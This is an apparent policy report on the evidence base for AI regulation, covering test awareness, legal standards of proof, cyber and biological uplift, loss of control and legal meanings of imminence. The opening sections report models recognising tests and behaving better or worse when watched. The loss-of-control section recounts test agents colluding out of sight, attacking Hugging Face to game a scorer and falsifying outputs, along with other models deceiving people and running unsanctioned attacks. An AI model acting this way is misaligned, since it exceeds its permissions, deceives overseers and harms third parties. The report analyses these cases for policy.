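*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models did better than their predecessors. *Like US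 models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones after a few months. However, *EvalDetectBench* prompted the models to look for tests, and a model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily consider the possibility while it works.

A model that recognises it is being tested can look safer than it is. Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered it internally to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when a sentence in the instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs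 without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous. In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, but their guess about its purpose mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real sessions only approximately.

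A regulator can't correct for models recognising that they are being tested by marking every score down. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so the overall rate of recognition is a poor guide to its effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reaches a similar view. Recognition distorts capability tests less than behaviour tests, because a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one it lacks. Records of real use are a valuable check on behaviour, but mostly only the developers have them.

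### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Many opponents of SB 1047 said that AI policy should be "evidence-based". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 19 co-authors explained evidence-based AI policy more fully in the journal *Science*.

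Bommasani and his co-authors begin by noting that fields disagree about what counts as credible evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled practice. They recommend focusing on marginal risk, the additional danger that AI poses compared with existing tools such as search engines, because this helps to identify new risks and suitable remedies.

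They want governments to act now by encouraging testing before release, requiring major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitoring harms after release. They would also protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. These researchers often have to defeat a model's safeguards to test them, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. Finally, they favour strengthening defences already known to be weak, such as the security of ordinary software, and agreeing in advance how to respond to particular findings.

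Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had published their paper a few months earlier, partly in answer to a 2024 article by 17 of the same authors. Their argument starts with who produces the evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of several prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. These ties may influence which questions researchers ask, though they don't make the findings false. Hiscott also cites an analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any possible negative effect.

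Casper and colleagues also argue that companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal motive to avoid keeping records, because an internal document describing a danger can help an opponent win a lawsuit. The paper quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting such things in writing. Unless companies have a duty to document risks, some of the evidence a legislature is waiting for may never exist.

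They add that some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory and others have no precedent, so a government that relies only on existing evidence will tend to neglect both. Their last premise is that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science and insisted that there wasn't enough evidence to act.

They therefore set out 15 goals for process rules that would produce the missing evidence. A government would establish an institute to study AI risks. Developers would register their frontier models and document their intended behaviour, computing power, security and shutdown procedures. They would assess the risks, have a third party assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them. After release they would monitor how people use the models, report incidents and label AI-generated content. The authorities would see the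 full documents and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals and the United States had met only one, setting up the institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had given courts the power to compare documents. American states have since acted on several of the goals, including incident reports, registration and, in Illinois, outside audits.

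Both papers warn that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation, and both call for laws that generate evidence through testing, disclosure and outside research. They differ more on how firm the rules should be. Casper and colleagues would require outside risk assessments, while Bommasani and his co-authors would encourage testing. Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds based on computing power as perhaps the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well, while the *Science* article warns against relying on them absolutely.

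On restrictions, the 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues are willing to postpone some restrictions, but they do not think limited understanding is always a sufficient reason to postpone them. Neither states how much evidence would justify blocking a release.

### Whether the tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents apply

By 1964 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies, and the US Surgeon General had endorsed the finding. Tobacco companies kept sponsoring research that made the link look unsettled. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Fossil-fuel companies also cast doubt on climate change, even though some of their own internal reports had forecast severe harm.

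Evidence about the worst AI dangers is much weaker than the evidence against tobacco was by the mid-1960s, when tobacco companies were contesting harm that independent scientists had already measured. Even researchers with no financial stake in AI disagree about the evidence, so a call for more research isn't in itself a sign of bad faith.

Outsiders depend more on AI companies for evidence than epidemiologists did on cigarette makers. An epidemiologist could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers without the industry's help. Nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model or its training records unless the company agrees. The tobacco precedent is therefore a strong reason to make companies disclose what they know, though it is only a weak reason to assume that AI is dangerous.

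Another difference, Hiscott notes, is that some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their own products. She offers the cynical explanation that they want regulators to think only they can solve the problem, and so to rely on them for guidance. If that is right, a legislature should seek independent confirmation of the companies' alarming findings as well as their reassuring ones.

The precedents are also a biased sample, because tobacco and fossil fuels are famous for having proved harmful. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after studies found bladder cancer in rats. Congress suspended the ban, required a warning label and called for more research, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues recommend for AI. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the rats' tumours doesn't apply to people, and Congress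 repealed the label in 2000. The demand for better evidence was right in that case, and the label did little damage in the meantime.

### Burden and standard of proof

Some cases will remain in doubt however much evidence a government collects. The burden of proof determines who must make the case, and the standard of proof determines how convincing it must be. American law offers several models, but they mostly cover what agencies and companies must prove, not legislatures. Courts generally uphold economic legislation if lawmakers had any rational basis for it, so Congress could restrict AI on weaker evidence than Amodei wants. Congress would then have to decide what a regulator must show before using its powers.

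The Supreme Court set a demanding standard in 1980, when it rejected a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the legal limit in air from 10 parts per million to 1 because it believed nobody could identify a safe level. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that the agency first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

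Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene significant. He left the range between them to the agency's judgment. He also wrote that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The agency did a detailed risk assessment and adopted the same limit in 1987, so workers waited seven more years for the protection.

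Under the Benzene model, an AI regulator would need at least a rough estimate of the risk before restricting a model. On paper, a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of the population meets the plurality's higher figure, because it gives each person a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. But the workplace agency could study people who had breathed benzene for years, whereas an AI regulator would have to defend the 1% without such a record. Its best evidence would be controlled trials and real incidents, and a theoretical argument would probably not be enough.

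In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court let a regulator act on less certain evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Lead was clearly poisonous, but scientists disagreed about how much of the lead in people's bodies came from car exhausts. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act against emissions that "will endanger" public health, and the court read this to include a risk of harm as well as proven harm. The judges wrote that they would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary and the science is uncertain. They added that a less likely harm can endanger the public as much as a more likely one if it is more severe.

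An AI regulator under this model could act on the combined evidence of a capability test, an inconclusive trial and several near misses. It would still have to explain its reasoning and answer contrary evidence. Congress would be wise to write the precautionary standard into the statute explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

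In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must prove that it is safe and effective, normally through controlled trials, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse approval if the evidence is inadequate. The company must also submit its plans before testing the drug on people, and the agency then has 30 days to block the tests before they begin. An equivalent law for AI would require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and to give the regulator a chance to object before they use a new model internally.

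Aircraft makers must also show that their aircraft are safe. For large passenger aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration requires that any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Makers can support such a figure by testing components and calculating how they might fail together. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for AI models, which Amodei describes as "grown rather than built".

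Testing alone can't supply the missing evidence. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can detect that it is being tested. A law that demanded aviation's standard would in effect ban frontier models. A workable approval law would have to accept weaker proof and state how much risk it allowed.

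A maker that bears the burden of proof also controls much of the evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated part of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. The agency did not fully understand a new flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests would run the same risk, so it would need its own experts or independent evaluators.

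A legislature could also divide the burden of proof. The regulator would first have to show, under a standard like the one in *Ethyl*, that a model probably has a dangerous capability. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards are adequate. The regulator could meet its burden with a positive test result, and the developer holds most of the information about the safeguards. But if a model hid the capability during testing, the regulator might never have enough evidence to shift the burden to the developer.

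## The evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The debate over binding rules centres on three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developer authorised and the developer can't promptly stop it. By December 2026, the evidence on cyberattacks included repeated government tests and some real attacks. The best public evidence on biological weapons was a single trial of models from mid-2025. Most of the evidence on loss of control came from accidents during testing.

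### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

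The Last Ones was an easy target. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked security tools that companies often have, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended one. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment.

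In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise on The Last Ones from the earlier Mythos Preview's three to the later version's six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had solved that simulation before. AISI also points out that a later version of the same model can change its estimates considerably, so a rule that required one test per named model could miss a large gain.

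AISI tracks progress by the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates are rough because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. The two newest models solved nearly all of those six, so the test could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

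AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck can't explain the difference. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

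The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building the network, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

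This result removes one of the main reservations about the April test, but others remain. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team was monitoring it or responding to intrusions. It was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations' networks today, did not use cloud services. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards, find a way into the network and avoid the people defending it.

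The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the agency also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as a conservative estimate, because AI could do better with a bigger budget, better tools or a human helper. The test may therefore overstate the threat to a bank with a good security team and understate the threat to a small firm without one.

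Irregular, a private security company, also found large gains when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its average on simulated attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27%. But neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

A developer's safeguards matter less if attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. AISI cautions that this finding does not show whether open models will match the later jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

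Criminals and governments already use AI in cyberattacks, though it is hard to tell how much difference AI makes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the second campaign, while people made a handful of important decisions. It also found that Claude's reports of obtaining information were sometimes false. Both accounts come from the company whose model the attackers used, and outsiders can't check the percentages.

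The NCSC's evidence is more recent and does not depend on a developer. The agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which interrupted services or compromised systems. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency said that the attackers exploited known weaknesses and that AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The harm the NCSC has seen so far therefore comes from more attacks of a familiar kind, whereas AISI's December test suggests that models can work out new ones.

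In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. The department took several services offline as a precaution but kept making payments, and it had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not explain what the AI had done. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools.

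Canada's government made a similar statement about its own networks on the same day. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) points out that neither government had published its evidence. The attacks did damage, but they are weak evidence for restricting AI models until investigators can say whether the attackers needed one.

### Biological weapons

The main question about biological weapons is how much easier AI makes it to develop them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other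 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to choose their own materials from a list. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

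Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for the trial to show whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, and with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

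The other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly every session it was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

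Hong and colleagues also pooled all the trial's tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. This analysis makes better use of the data than the comparison they had planned, but it deserves less weight because they chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

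Amodei gives a higher figure, writing that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. Anthropic had also tested planning, whereas Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work. In a trial published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Someone with a much better plan may still fail in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues' participants often did.

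Hong and colleagues' data show no sign that small advantages multiply across steps, which might have reconciled the two sets of figures. If AI made someone 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent steps, they would be about 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. But the model puts the gain for the three central tasks together at a factor of only 1.32.

The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA assembly task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows better than text how to handle equipment. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models, while the other group became more convinced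 that the models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models may make fewer mistakes and users may get better at asking for help. The trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one process, but an attacker might have some training and more than eight weeks. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so a legislature that relies on this one is judging models more than a year out of date.

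The trial is fairly independent of the AI companies. Most of the researchers work for Active Site, an organisation in Massachusetts. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. A poor result for AI would suit companies that want to avoid regulation, but the advance registration and blind assessment make interference unlikely.

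Hong and colleagues studied whether novices could recreate a virus whose sequence is already known. AI might help trained scientists create a new weapon, which is a different danger that Anthropic assesses separately. A trial with undergraduates can't measure that danger, and outsiders depend heavily on the developers' own assessments of it. No publicly known biological attack has yet resulted from an AI model's help.

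### Loss of control

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the research nonprofit METR investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

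Faults in the test left some agents with tasks that nobody could complete. They looked for other ways to get a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents had already found a quick way to produce the right answers, but they didn't use it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

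The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents active in the discussions at the time took part. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained output that agents had falsified, always in small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. Where agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they wrote about the scorer and not about deceiving people.

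This is much better evidence that agents will cheat recklessly than that they want power. The attack still fits the definition of loss of control fairly well, because OpenAI didn't authorise it or promptly stop it. It ended around 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

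OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. It also said that the agents had broken into four accounts on four other services (Fortune, 2026). The harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to the test. The incident is therefore closer to a near miss than to a disaster, and one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

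OpenAI set the period that the outside investigators could examine, agreed the list of questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators spent six days on its premises and could not run the main model involved. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

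These limits don't cast much doubt on the main findings, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to make the incident look worse, but they do leave gaps. OpenAI has said that agents had been communicating in this way during training since May, and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators didn't examine either claim. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances, which a legislature considering a halt to training would most want to know.

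In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of one of its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive real people, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. This evidence is unusually useful because AISI published the number of runs as well as the number of bad outcomes. Most reports of near misses omit the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether the behaviour is common or extremely rare.

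AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing had resumed by the start of October. Better security may therefore prevent some such incidents even if the underlying problem in the models remains unsolved. It is less clear that the same precautions would work against more capable models.

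Other developers have had similar failures. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports, and Google has also disclosed a breach. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three organisations and blamed tests it had configured wrongly, according to a July 2026 report by Anadolu Agency. Poor engineering at one company therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the best documented cases arose in cyber tests, where the operators had asked the models to hack something, so they don't show how often a model would go beyond its task in ordinary office work.

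AISI has since tried to measure the tendency in simulations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). Since models may recognise a simulation, these rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting accidents.

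### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research cause no direct harm, but they could make the other dangers arrive sooner and leave less time to respond. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on new models. He thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself within one or two years.

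In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that the 26% refers to working time and that Claude does its share instantly. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so the work gets done only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to do half the work. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead. It could be smaller if researchers spend time checking Claude's work or waiting for computing power.

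The 26% is therefore weak evidence of an imminent explosion in AI progress, but the rise from under 1% in six months is a good reason to keep measuring. An outside auditor would need access to Anthropic's internal records to check either finding.

### Comparing the evidence

Several of these findings come only from developers. Anthropic is the only source for its measurements of biological uplift, for Claude's share of its research and for the finding about the pace of progress. It is also the main source on how criminals and Chinese state hackers used Claude. The public knows about the breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google mainly because those companies disclosed them. Only OpenAI has described what its agents did before and after the period that the outside investigators studied.

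A company has little reason to invent a breach that embarrasses it, so these admissions are credible, but they don't show how many breaches other companies have failed to notice or report. Claims about what a model can do require more caution, because a company may impress customers by reporting the same abilities that alarm regulators.

The ratings in the table are judgments about the public evidence up to early December 2026. They do not rank the dangers by how much harm each could do.

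| Danger | Kind of evidence | Independence of the source | Realised harm | Understanding of the route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Strong: repeated tests on simulated networks and records of real attacks | High for AISI and the NCSC; low for Anthropic's reports of misuse | Yes: theft, extortion and interrupted services, though AI's contribution is often unclear | Good |
| Biological weapons | Moderate: one randomised trial in a laboratory, with mid-2025 models, and tests of written plans | Fairly high for the trial, which had some industry funding; low for Anthropic's measurements | None publicly known | Partial: the steps are known, but AI's effect on the whole process is not |
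| Loss of control | Moderate: several near misses and some simulations | High for AISI; moderate for the Hugging Face investigation; low for other companies' disclosures | Limited: unauthorised access to real systems and attempts to deceive real people | Partial for cheating during tests; poor for a catastrophe |
| Automated AI research | Weak: a company's estimates of its own work | Low: Anthropic alone | None directly | Poor: faster research would have to worsen some other danger |

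## When a danger is imminent

The evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control shows what models can do and what some have already done, but not when a catastrophe might happen. Amodei wanted evidence of imminent danger, and lawyers use "imminent" in at least three ways. It can describe an impending harm, which is about to happen; a present danger, whose causes are already in place although nobody knows when the harm will come; or a closing window, which is the last chance to prevent a harm that may be years away.

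Two people could agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether the danger is imminent, because one means that harm is about to happen and the other means that the danger already exists. A government that waits until harm is about to happen will act much later than one that acts once the danger exists.

### Three meanings in law

The best-known definition of an imminent harm comes from a dispute over a steamboat, the Caroline. Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* recounts how American sympathisers helped Canadian rebels in December 1837. The steamboat carried men and supplies to the rebels' base, an island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. The local British commander planned to destroy the ship there, but by nightfall it had returned to the New York shore. His men attacked it anyway, killed two people and sent the burning ship over Niagara Falls.

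Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that to justify attacking a supply ship moored for the night, Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. According to the History News Network, Britain replied that the attack met this test, though it admitted that it should have explained itself or apologised. So even a very strict definition did not settle whether the ship was an imminent threat.

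American environmental law has a looser standard, which suits a present danger. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal statute on waste, the government can sue anyone whose waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The original 1976 act covered only waste that "is presenting" such a danger. Congress changed the words to "may present" in 1980, according to the notes to *Imminent hazard* in the U.S. Code, and gave citizens a similar right to sue in 1984.

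In *Meghrig et al. v. KFC Western, Inc* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim for the cost of cleaning up petroleum that no longer endangered anyone. The danger must exist when the suit begins, although people may not feel its effects until later. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt, Inc* (2006), the First Circuit appeals court gave the example of a carcinogen released today that may cause cancer in twenty years, which it considered an imminent threat despite the delay.

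Courts have applied this standard to very old pollution. From 1895 to 1954, a chemical company piled up chromium waste beside the Hackensack River in New Jersey. When residents sued in 1995, there were about 1.5 million tons of it, and no particular disaster was approaching. In *Interfaith Community Organization v. Honeywell International, Inc.* (2005), the Third Circuit held that the residents needed to show only a potential for an imminent threat of serious harm, and did not have to prove a particular amount of harm. The court also accepted that any mistake in applying the standard should favour protection. Honeywell, the company's successor, had to dig up the waste and remove it.

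The science was less certain in the Maine case, which was about mercury from a chemical plant on the Penobscot River. The plaintiffs' main expert thought serious harm was "highly likely" but admitted that he had not done the research to establish it. The First Circuit compared his evidence to smoke that justifies looking for a fire. It upheld an order for Mallinckrodt, a former owner of the plant, to pay for a study of the river, including about $4 million for laboratory work.

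Mallinckrodt had argued that the statute was an emergency remedy that should apply only when grave harm was more likely than not. Otherwise, it said, any release of hazardous waste would qualify and "imminent" would mean nothing. The court answered that Congress had chosen the word "may". It added that this statute, unlike some others with similar wording, was not headed "Emergency Powers". The trial judge had also kept some limits by excluding risks that were remote in time, completely speculative or trivial.

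These cases show that an AI regulator that could act when a model "may present" an imminent danger would need far less evidence than one that had to show the model "is presenting" it. Anthropic's draft bill refers to an "imminent enumerated risk", and without a definition, a court would have to decide which meaning applies.

The idea of a closing window comes from debates about self-defence before an attack. Missiles and terrorism made it harder to defend a rule that a country must wait until the last moment to act. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments judge imminence by several factors, including the probability and likely scale of the attack and whether the defender will have another chance to act effectively. Under his proposal, a government could judge an attack imminent without knowing exactly where it would happen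 or what form it would take. Britain's Attorney General endorsed these factors in 2017.

The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international lawyers of how the law applies to cyber operations, calls the same idea the "last feasible window of opportunity". But it also requires the attacker to be clearly committed to attacking. Without that condition, a country could attack a rival merely because the rival was growing stronger, which most lawyers regard as illegal preventive war. The condition is hard to apply to AI, where the danger may come from an accident or from someone nobody has identified.

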